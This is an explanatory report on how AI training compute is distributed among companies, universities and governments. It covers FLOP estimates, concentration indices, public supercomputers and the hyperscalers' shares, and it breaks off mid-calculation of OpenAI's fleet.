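# The concentration of AI training compute in private firms and its effects on markets, consumers and citizens

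## What training compute is and why its distribution might matter

Training compute is the arithmetic used to build an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A modern model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer runs data through the function repeatedly, changing the parameters slightly each time to improve the outputs. For the most capable models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a data centre. Private companies hold most of those chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that the distribution of this computing power among AI developers affects markets, consumers and citizens, and that there may therefore be good reasons to help universities, civil society and governments use more of it.

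People use the word "compute" loosely. In its primer *What is “compute”, and why does it matter?*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, lists three senses: the number of calculations in a task, the chips, and the chips together with their software. For questions of ownership, it is useful to define compute as the computing capacity that builds and runs AI, which a company can own or rent. Training compute is the total amount of calculation a developer has used to train one model.

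### Chips, training runs and inference

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure the total amount of calculation, while FLOP per second measure speed. AI chips are fast because they do many small calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for computer graphics. Nvidia now dominates GPUs for AI, while Google and Amazon have their own chip designs, the TPU and Trainium respectively. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference point for comparing chips. The reference sheet *Hardware Assumptions and Units* gives its peak speed as about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and so faster to process.

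Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second (the H100's 16-bit figure, rounded up). No chip works at its peak all the time, because it stands idle while data travel between chips or in and out of memory, so take 40% as the share of the peak that the developer really gets. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

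One chip working at the same rate would need more than 24,000 years, and a cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 25 years. The example is realistic, because Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases on AI hardware and models, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any model for which it has an estimate. According to Sastry and colleagues, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2024.

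Developers spend this much because it has worked. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and the number of parameters grow together, roughly as a power law: error ∝ C^(−α), where C is training compute and α is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by the same small percentage, so steady progress by this route takes exponentially more compute. The law predicts average error better than it predicts when a model will manage a particular task. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Still, Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, while the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference with larger budgets and larger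 clusters.

Before the final training run, developers also use compute for experiments, including small trial models, tests of new methods and runs they abandon partway. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such work, and that other laboratories show the same pattern. A newcomer that could pay only for a single run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have no experiments of its own to learn from, while established developers improve their models by trial and error.

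Once a model is trained, running it to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute, but serving hundreds of millions of people takes a great deal. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that inference used the majority of all AI compute, citing among others an estimate of 90% for Amazon's cloud. Inference takes a smaller share at the companies that build the leading models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. These figures are compatible with the older estimates, which cover all of a big cloud company's machine learning. Much of that is routine work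 for ordinary products, whereas developing new models is central to OpenAI's and Anthropic's business.

Training, experiments and inference can often share the same chips, since all three mostly involve multiplying large grids of numbers. According to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak customer demand to save money. This sharing has limits, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast links between them, while a single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen. But the overlap is wide enough that nobody can tell from a company's chips how much of its compute is for training. Evidence about who could train a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of the day, therefore has to start from total AI compute.

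### Counting unlike chips

Calculating that total requires a common unit for Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, usually the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion operations per second, compared with the H100's 1,979 trillion, so each counts as about two thirds of an H100.

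H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak arithmetic speed from its specification sheet, not the useful work it does. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as exactly 1.00 H100-equivalents. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, it has the same calculating core as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at inference. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory for each piece. This fetching often limits how fast the model can answer.

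Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy. Its *AI chips* later reported, in November 2026, that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. A company with mostly new chips can therefore probably do more of this work than its total in H100-equivalents suggests. This flaw matters when ranking companies with similar totals, but hardly matters when one company owns ten times as much compute as another.

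### Owning, using and controlling compute

The owner of compute holds the chips, the user runs work on them, and the controller can decide or veto what runs on them. One institution may fill all three roles, as in a university laboratory with its own small cluster, but in the commercial AI industry the roles are often divided among different organizations.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for example, owns very little of its hardware and rents nearly all of it from cloud companies, including Google. Google also has its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves the chips that Google rents to Anthropic out of DeepMind's total because Anthropic uses them, although Google owns them. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's two largest suppliers of compute, and both also hold stakes in it and resell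 its models through their clouds (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026).

It is harder to say who controls the chips in this arrangement. Anthropic decides what to run on the capacity it rents. When a cloud company runs Claude for its own customers, Epoch AI notes, the developer may lack "operational control" and be unable to move those chips over to research. In both cases, as Sastry and colleagues stress, whoever possesses a chip can cut off its network connection or its power. A contract may forbid that, and a cloud company has its own reasons to keep a very large customer happy. Contracts also bind the customer. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over the next decade, according to Fortune (2026).

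Someone who neither owns nor uses the hardware can also control who gets it. In October 2022, for example, the US government prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI.

### Measuring concentration

Economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, to summarise how far a few firms dominate a market. If four firms owned all the AI chips in a small country, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index would be 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten equal firms would give 1,000 and a single owner 10,000. Squaring gives larger firms extra weight, so the firm with 40% of the chips accounts for more than half of the index.

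Now suppose the largest firm rents half of its chips to four independent developers, each of which gets 5% of the national total. The index is still 3,000 if chips are counted by owner. If they are counted by user, the shares are 30, 20, 20 and 10%, plus four of 5%, and the index drops to 1,900. Which number better describes the country depends on who controls the rented chips. The higher number is more accurate if the owner can remove tenants when they begin to compete with it, and the lower one is more accurate if the tenants have long contracts that a court will enforce. The answer also depends on how the market is defined, for instance on whether it includes a firm that keeps all its chips for itself.

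### The argument of Sastry and colleagues

Sastry and colleagues point to two properties that make compute a plausible source of power over the other ingredients of AI. Compute is excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it, and rival, meaning that a chip in use by one user is unavailable to another. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are published. Skilled people matter too, but they can resign and go elsewhere.

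The argument about distribution takes up a few paragraphs of a long paper, under the heading "Subsidizing compute access". The paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere, and they state that not all of them endorse every claim in it. They note that industry holds most compute and suggest, with few steps in between, that other sectors may deserve support. The version below fills in the missing steps, partly from nearby remarks in the paper.

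1. Private firms hold most AI compute. (Empirical.)
2. Nobody can build capable AI without a great deal of compute. (Empirical.)
3. The holders of compute therefore face few competitors, which affects consumers. (Empirical; whether the effect is a harm rests partly on values.)
4. The holders also decide what AI to build and who may examine it, which affects citizens. (Empirical as to who decides; how much say citizens should have is a matter of values.)
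5. So there may be reason to support the use of compute by universities, civil society and governments. (A conclusion about what to do, which rests on values as well as on the facts above.)

Premise 1 concerns a sector and doesn't specify how many firms share the compute. If a thousand private firms of equal size held all of it, the premise would be true, but the concentration index would be only 10, which is very low. The claim in premise 3 that holders face few competitors also requires that the holders are few, or that few of them will rent to a newcomer on fair terms. As evidence, Sastry and colleagues note that three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the cloud market outside China when they wrote, and that most major developers of large models were subsidiaries or partners of those three.

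Whether premise 2 holds depends on what "capable" means. Without large amounts of compute, they write, "there are experiments one simply cannot run", and products one cannot build. They also say that specialised systems have done impressive things with far less compute. So the premise is most plausible for general-purpose models at the frontier, while a hospital that wants a program to read X-rays may never need that much compute.

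The passage covers consumers only briefly. The AI Now Institute puts the point more strongly, arguing that concentrated compute lets dominant firms "extract rents from consumers and small businesses", that is, charge more than a competitive market would allow. Researchers can measure prices and choice. But suppose a market with three sellers charges more than a market with thirty and improves its products faster. Data alone would not be enough to settle whether its customers are worse off, because people differ in how much they value low prices, variety and speed of progress.

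Premise 4 could hold even where competition is fierce, because twenty rival companies may all neglect research that earns nothing and refuse outsiders a close look at their systems. Sastry and colleagues worry mainly about universities. Academic compute has grown far more slowly than industry's, which is one reason professors leave for companies. They fear this means fewer teachers for the next generation of researchers and less work on public goods or on verifying companies' claims. That counts as a loss to citizens only if the public has some claim to independent knowledge of the technology or to a part in directing it.

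The argument concludes only that there "may be good reasons" for support, but even this does not follow from the first four premises alone. It also requires that the benefits be worth the public money and that giving other sectors compute would help address the problem. Whether it would help depends on the form of support. Sastry and colleagues observe that credits for researchers to spend with existing cloud companies are quick to set up but can strengthen those companies. The AI Now Institute doubts that access to compute would by itself change the market dynamics that produced the concentration.

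## How much compute companies, universities and governments hold

In January 2019 the most powerful known AI supercomputer belonged to the US government. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025 the most powerful was Colossus in Memphis, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had installed 200,000 chips at an estimated cost of $7 billion. Colossus had about seven times as many chips as Summit and, because each chip was much faster, 57 times the peak speed.

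*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the main public study of who owns AI compute, compares the two machines. The study is relevant to Sastry and colleagues' first premise, that private firms hold most AI compute. The researchers ran automated web searches for every 12-day window from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract the names of possible clusters from some 20,000 web pages, and checked the candidates by hand. They also drew on company announcements and existing lists, and compiled a dataset of about 500 systems.

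The dataset includes only systems that had chips suited to AI training, all on one campus, and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when they started work. By March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100-equivalents, which excludes small companies' clusters and typical university clusters with a few hundred chips. The exclusion is reasonable for studying who could train a large model, but it makes the dataset a poor guide to everyday academic computing.

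Pilz and colleagues classed a system as private if a company owns it, public if a government body or university does, and mixed if it has owners from both sectors or if a government paid for more than a quarter of a private project. Companies' share of total performance rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. These figures measure performance in 16-bit arithmetic. If each chip is measured at its fastest speed in any of the usual number formats, companies' share in 2025 is about 85%.

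According to Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, the total computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, or about 34-fold over six years, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year. Governments continued to build a small number of machines for science. Companies built dozens because they had to serve millions of users as well as train models. Companies moved to the top of the list of known systems only recently, since Oak Ridge's Frontier, a government machine, still led it in June 2023.

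### Checking the shares against the growth rates

The two growth rates do not quite fit the shares. Suppose private owners had 40 units of compute in 2019 and public owners 60. Six years later:

private: 40 × 2.7⁶ ≈ 15,500

public: 60 × 1.8⁶ ≈ 2,040

private share: 15,500 ÷ 17,540 ≈ 88%

The measured private share is 80%. Part of the gap between the measured and calculated shares comes from the mixed machines, which make up about 5% of the total but are counted in neither growth rate. Without them, the measured private share is 80 out of 95, or 84%. Rounding the growth rates also contributes, because six years of compounding magnifies small differences. If the real rates were 2.65 and 1.84, the calculation would give 86%.

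The rest probably comes from how researchers estimate a growth rate. They usually fit a straight line to the logarithms of many totals over the whole period, and that line need not pass through the actual values for 2019 and 2025. If private compute was above the line in 2019 or below it in 2025, applying the slope to the actual 2019 value overestimates the 2025 share. A single machine can also shift the actual values. Colossus accounts for about a sixth of the performance in the dataset, and without it the private share in 2025 would be about 76%.

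So the discrepancy is no reason to distrust the finding, though it does show that "80%" is good only to within several points. (The paper also gives growth rates of 2.7 and 1.9, but those describe the leading machines in each sector, not the totals.)

### What the dataset leaves out

More seriously, the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues estimated this by comparing their list with estimates of chip production and the largest companies' holdings. Coverage is very uneven. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's H100s, about 5% of Google's and none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the TPUs that Google makes for itself. Governments, by contrast, tend to publicise their machines.

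Companies therefore probably own a larger share of the compute missing from the dataset than of the compute in it. As an extreme case, suppose the dataset includes every public machine but only 15% of what companies own. The 80 units of private compute in the dataset would then represent 533 actual units, compared with 15 public units, and the public share would be below 3%.

Under the same correction, the 40 private units visible in 2019 would represent 267, against 60 public ones, so companies would already have held more than 80% of the total. If that correction holds for 2019, governments never held most AI compute in the period, and the rise from 40% to 80% partly reflects which machines their owners chose to announce. The ratio of private to public compute is a safer measure of the trend. It rose about eightfold in the dataset, from 0.67 to 5.3, and would have risen as much in reality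 if companies were equally secretive in 2019 and 2025.

A count based on chip sales doesn't depend on clusters being announced, and it gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers alone owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025.

China is the largest unknown, because its local governments and state-owned firms have paid for many data centres and the owners publish little, but the country's total capacity limits how much the state could hold. The market research firm IDC, cited by Pilz and colleagues, put China's 16-bit capacity at the end of 2024 at 7.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 730,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a world stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025, after tripling in a year, which implies a little under 7 million at the end of 2024. If the Chinese state had owned every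 chip in the country, it would have held about 11% of the world total, so the first premise holds on any of these counts.

### Counting models instead of chips

The sectors also differ in how many AI models they produce. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 95 "notable" models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, universities one, collaborations between companies and universities five, and other organisations two. An earlier study that Pilz and colleagues cite found that academic institutions' share of large-scale models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

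These numbers are only a rough guide to compute, because a model that one laboratory trained on a few dozen chips counts the same as Grok 4. Epoch AI's staff also choose the notable models by hand, based on advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. A university group that builds ten useful but little-cited models for ecologists may not appear. A company that releases many versions can appear often, and OpenAI has 19 entries for 2025.

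The count is also based on where a model's makers work, not on who owns the chips. OpenAI trained its models on rented hardware. The French company Mistral probably trained Mistral Large on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, according to Pilz and colleagues. Although universities produced only one notable model on their own, Tsinghua University in Beijing took part in four.

The count shows that academics now rarely lead the development of the models that other researchers notice most. Lack of compute is an obvious explanation, but companies also pay engineers more, hold more data on how people use AI, and have products to sell, while a professor's career depends on papers. The count cannot separate these causes. Comparing universities that have more chips with those that have fewer would better isolate the effect of compute.

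### Public machines, running and planned

The TOP500 list, the usual ranking of supercomputers, makes the public sector look stronger in AI compute than it is. LineShine, at a national centre in Shenzhen, is first on the November list (TOP500, 2026). But taking part is voluntary and companies gain little by it. The list also ranks machines by how fast they solve linear equations with 64-bit numbers, while AI work uses 16-bit numbers or smaller. Pilz and colleagues point out that Japan's public machine Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle have similar TOP500 scores, yet Eagle is nearly seven times as fast at 8 bits because it has GPUs and Fugaku doesn't.

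H100-equivalents allow a fairer comparison. The table compares some of the best-known public machines with the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It measures chips at 16-bit precision, but an 8-bit comparison gives nearly the same result for all the newer chips.

| Machine | Holder | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | about 44,000 | 44,000 | running |
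| JUPITER | EuroHPC and Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | about 24,000 | 24,000 | running |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | about 38,000 | 14,600 | running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, with AMD | over 4,000 | 10,000 | running since 2026 |
| Horizon | University of Texas at Austin | 4,000 | 10,000 | open to early users, November 2026 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, UK | 5,448 | 5,400 | running |
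| Equinox | Argonne National Laboratory, US | 10,000 | 25,000 | in development, July 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 | 250,000 | in development, July 2026 |
| OpenAI's fleet | mostly cloud companies | not public | 1,700,000 | running, end of 2025 |

The six running public machines add up to about 108,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of OpenAI's fleet. The table leaves out Argonne's very large Aurora machine and many smaller clusters. Even if these doubled the public total, it would be only about an eighth of what OpenAI used. Epoch AI calls its OpenAI estimate tentative, and roughly half of that fleet served customers instead of doing research, but the gap is still large after allowing for both. The comparison also favours the public machines, because it uses their late 2026 capacity and OpenAI's fleet from a year earlier. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold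 over the year.

At 40% of peak speed, a training run as large as Grok 4's would take about four years using all of Lux or Horizon, and about eleven months using all of El Capitan. No public laboratory would dedicate an entire machine to one run for that long, because hundreds of research groups share each one.

#### The United States

The main sources of American public compute are the Energy Department, which runs the largest machines at its national laboratories, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for machines at universities.

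Horizon is the NSF's biggest investment in computing so far. Yarbrough (2026) reports in *Horizon Opens to Early Users* that, with it, the Texas Advanced Computing Center has nearly 5,500 GPUs and more computing power than any other US university. The table puts Horizon at 10,000 H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's ratio of about 2.5 per chip. The university gives Horizon's speed as 20 exaFLOPS (2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second) at 16 bits, which would equal about 20,000 H100s. That is twice the normal speed of Horizon's chips, so it probably assumes a shortcut in which the chips skip zeros in the data.

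The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is the programme closest to what Sastry and colleagues had in mind. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024 to give researchers, teachers and students access to computing, data and models. It mainly matches applicants with capacity that others own. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* names 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors as partners. One group used its computing time to train a model that identifies crop pests from pictures, and another used it to test whether attackers can make AI coding assistants insert malicious code.

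The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but the NSF is turning it into a permanent programme, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September 2026 the agency created an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads together with the Texas centre. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the award at $35 million over five years. The money pays for a national portal, user support, training and coordination. That is $7 million a year, a thousandth of what Colossus's hardware cost.

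By then the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators. If they split all of Horizon equally among themselves, each would have about eleven H100-equivalents. That is enough to adapt an existing model or study how a mid-sized one works, but not to train a model near the frontier.

The Department of Energy's newest supercomputer, Lux, is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI. The department planned to deploy Lux in early 2026 (Department of Energy, 2025), and *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live on 20 November.

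Much larger systems exist only as plans. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago will get Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia chips, in 2026, and later Solstice, with 100,000. But in July 2026 both were "still in early stages of development", according to *Genesis Mission*, a web page of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF). That same month Argonne was asking companies how to build and pay for a centre with 100,000 GPUs. Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the centre's first phase alone would need at least $6 billion of private finance within 18 months.

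Solstice, which does not yet exist, would have more than twice the combined capacity of the six working machines in the table, but only about 15% of the capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Counting it would raise the American public sector's compute from a few per cent of OpenAI's to nearer a fifth.

Private investment in AI also far exceeds government spending in the United States. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI. Both sums cover all kinds of AI and include expenses such as salaries and software, so they indicate the scale of each sector's resources but not its spending on chips.

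#### Europe, the United Kingdom and India

In March 2025, the dataset of Pilz and colleagues included about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union, public and private, against 850,000 in the United States. The supercomputer JUPITER has since added about half the EU's March total. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers together, owns JUPITER jointly with its German hosts. By November 2025, JUPITER had become the first machine outside the United States on the TOP500 list to pass 10¹⁸ 64-bit operations per second, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025).

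EuroHPC is also setting up "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres that offer chips and technical help to start-ups, small companies and researchers. By October 2025 it had chosen 19. Some use existing machines, such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo, while others were waiting for new ones. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for several "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which would make each one about as large as Solstice. The sites had not been chosen by the end of 2025.

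The UK's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. The British government promised in January 2025 to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. India instead subsidises the use of GPUs that private data-centre companies own, through its IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. By late 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 GPUs of various types to start-ups, researchers and public bodies under the scheme.

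### Machines that are hard to classify

India's programme shows why counting compute by owner can mislead. The GPUs are privately owned, but the government decides who may use them at the lower price. Such a cluster would count as private in Pilz and colleagues' dataset unless the state had paid for more than a quarter of it.

State-backed companies raise a similar difficulty on a much larger scale. Epoch AI labels several planned sites in the Gulf "Public/Private", including those of HUMAIN, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The largest is a campus in Abu Dhabi that G42, an Emirati AI company, is to build. Epoch AI very roughly estimates, from the campus's planned power supply of 5 gigawatts, that it will hold 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, about as many as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. Classifying this one site as public or private could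 therefore shift each sector's share of the world's compute by many percentage points. The classification would be little guide to who uses the chips, though, since American companies are to operate the campus with G42, and OpenAI is to use part of it.

In some cases the classification may hide the state's role. China Telecom, a state-owned company, developed TeleChat2-115B, one of the largest Chinese models that Pilz and colleagues list. Read literally, their rule counts a cluster that such a company funds with its own money as private, because a company owns it. That label is misleading on whether governments can steer AI development, though it may be roughly accurate on whether a university could get access to spare chips.

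Governments that want more compute of their own often end up with these mixed arrangements. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China and describes the national programmes other governments have started in response. To be included, a project needs substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data, but it does not need to be publicly owned. A country can therefore greatly increase the compute within its borders while companies own and run nearly all of it.

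Lux, a machine at a national laboratory, is hard to classify as public or private. The laboratory runs it, but AMD, which makes its chips, shared the cost with the Energy Department. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, half of the machine's yearly 3.5 million node-hours (hours of use of one eight-chip server) go to the Genesis Mission. The other half is for paying users from the public or private sector. AMD will use some of that time to develop and test its own products, and will offer some to partners. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, which is a tenth of the machine's capacity in that period and far more than most university groups could buy. If only the Genesis half counts as public, the public share of Lux is about 5,000 H100-equivalents.

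In exchange for those hours, the department got a large machine quickly and at lower cost. Private funders would pay a much larger share of Argonne's planned centre, so the terms matter more there. A laboratory that hosts 100,000 GPUs but can assign only a third of their time in practice holds about 33,000 GPUs' worth of compute.

Universities also use privately owned compute by renting it from cloud companies. NAIRR's private partners contribute such capacity, and any professor with a budget can rent it. Pilz and colleagues note, however, that renting more than a few thousand chips is usually too expensive for academics, even for short periods. At $2 per chip-hour, 3,000 chips for 30 days cost $4.3 million, more than half of the NAIRR operations centre's yearly budget. Renting therefore widens access to small and medium-sized experiments but barely changes who can run the largest ones.

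The word "public" also covers very different institutions. El Capitan, the largest public AI machine that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes plans for two more machines, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory. Such machines add to a government's capacity without giving outside researchers any computing time. The dataset has no separate category for civil society, which Sastry and colleagues name alongside universities and governments. A charity or consumer group that wants to run large experiments has to rent chips, find a partner or apply to use someone else's.

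## Which companies own the compute and which use it

Private companies hold most AI compute, but ownership and use are distributed differently. A small group of hyperscalers, the very large data-centre companies, owns most of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic use more AI compute than almost any other company, but they have to rent chips. Use is spread across a more mixed group of companies, and the five best-equipped AI developers probably had less than half of the total compute at the end of 2025.

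### The owners

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google owned by far the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of those were in TPUs of its own design. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total.

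No company publishes a full inventory of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from the maker's revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. Dividing them is easy for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, because until the end of 2025 the company that designed them also owned them. It is harder for Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells to them through server manufacturers. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share of that half.

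Epoch AI then checks these shares against each company's capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, even though Meta was rushing to build AI data centres. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%. It also allows for discounts. If hyperscalers buy half of all chips at 10% below the full price, the average price is 95% of the full price, so each dollar buys hyperscalers 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06 times as many chips as it would at the average price.

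The method follows recorded sales, so it can lose track of a chip after the first buyer. Epoch AI separately estimates that buyers in mainland China obtained between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Including these chips would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot list individually, mostly smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI notes that the count also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chip designs, though these chips are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. Epoch AI assigns all of a data centre to the technology company even when outside investors own part of it.

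These choices can change the result by several percentage points. Epoch AI has also estimated the five companies' share at about two thirds, up from about 60%. Both estimates show a modest rise over two years, but it may not have continued. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to its other customers grew faster than its sales to the top five.

It is also becoming harder to tell who owns new TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs that year, so it is no longer safe to count every new one as Google's.

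### A concentration index for ownership

Adding the squares of the companies' shares gives a rough concentration index. If, based on the figures above, Google has 25%, Meta 10%, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle 12% each, the index is 625 + 100 + 432 = 1,157. The equal shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are a simplification, since their actual shares differ.

Epoch AI's more detailed figures allow a better estimate. Epoch's models directly estimate Google's fleet at 5.0 million H100-equivalents and Meta's at 2.3 million, out of a world total of about 20 million. The shares of the other three companies in the table are reconstructed from each company's part of Nvidia's sales, plus Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and an allowance for the AMD chips that Microsoft bought. The results are then scaled so that all five companies' shares add up to 71%.

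| Owner | Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 17 | 289 |
| Amazon | 12 | 144 |
| Meta | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | 5.5 | 30 |
| All five | 71 | 1,220 |

The smaller owners add little to the index. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that rent out mainly AI chips, had about 4%, and xAI had about 3%. Together they add about 26 points. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so no owner in the remaining 22% should have more than about 4%, and that group can add 95 points at most. The full index is therefore between about 1,250 and 1,340.

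Under the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, and the agencies usually call a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated. Ownership of AI compute is in the lower half of the moderate range. A large merger could quickly raise the index, which increases by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares when they combine. If Google bought Microsoft's chips, the index would rise by 850, to more than 2,000. The agencies also presume harm when a merged firm has over 30% of a market and the index rises by more than 100, so they would presume harm even if Google bought Oracle.

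But competition agencies calculate the index for markets in which customers choose between sellers, and the world's stock of AI chips is not such a market. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, and Google kept about half of its machine-learning compute for its own use. An index of 1,300 measures how widely ownership of the chips is spread, but a customer looking for 10,000 chips next month may find that only one or two owners have any to spare.

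### The users

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total compute over time. It reported the total as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert the 1.9 gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI has to decide whether the figure covers only computing equipment or also includes cooling. It thinks it 90% likely that OpenAI meant the equipment alone and, after small corrections for rounding and reporting errors, arrives at about 1.95 gigawatts.

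The next step is to work out which chips drew that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of models as Nvidia's recent sales. Together with its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt can run about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, and a megawatt of those gives about 1,210. OpenAI's mix of old and new chips works out at about 890 per megawatt:

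1,950 megawatts × 890 ≈ 1.74 million H100-equivalents

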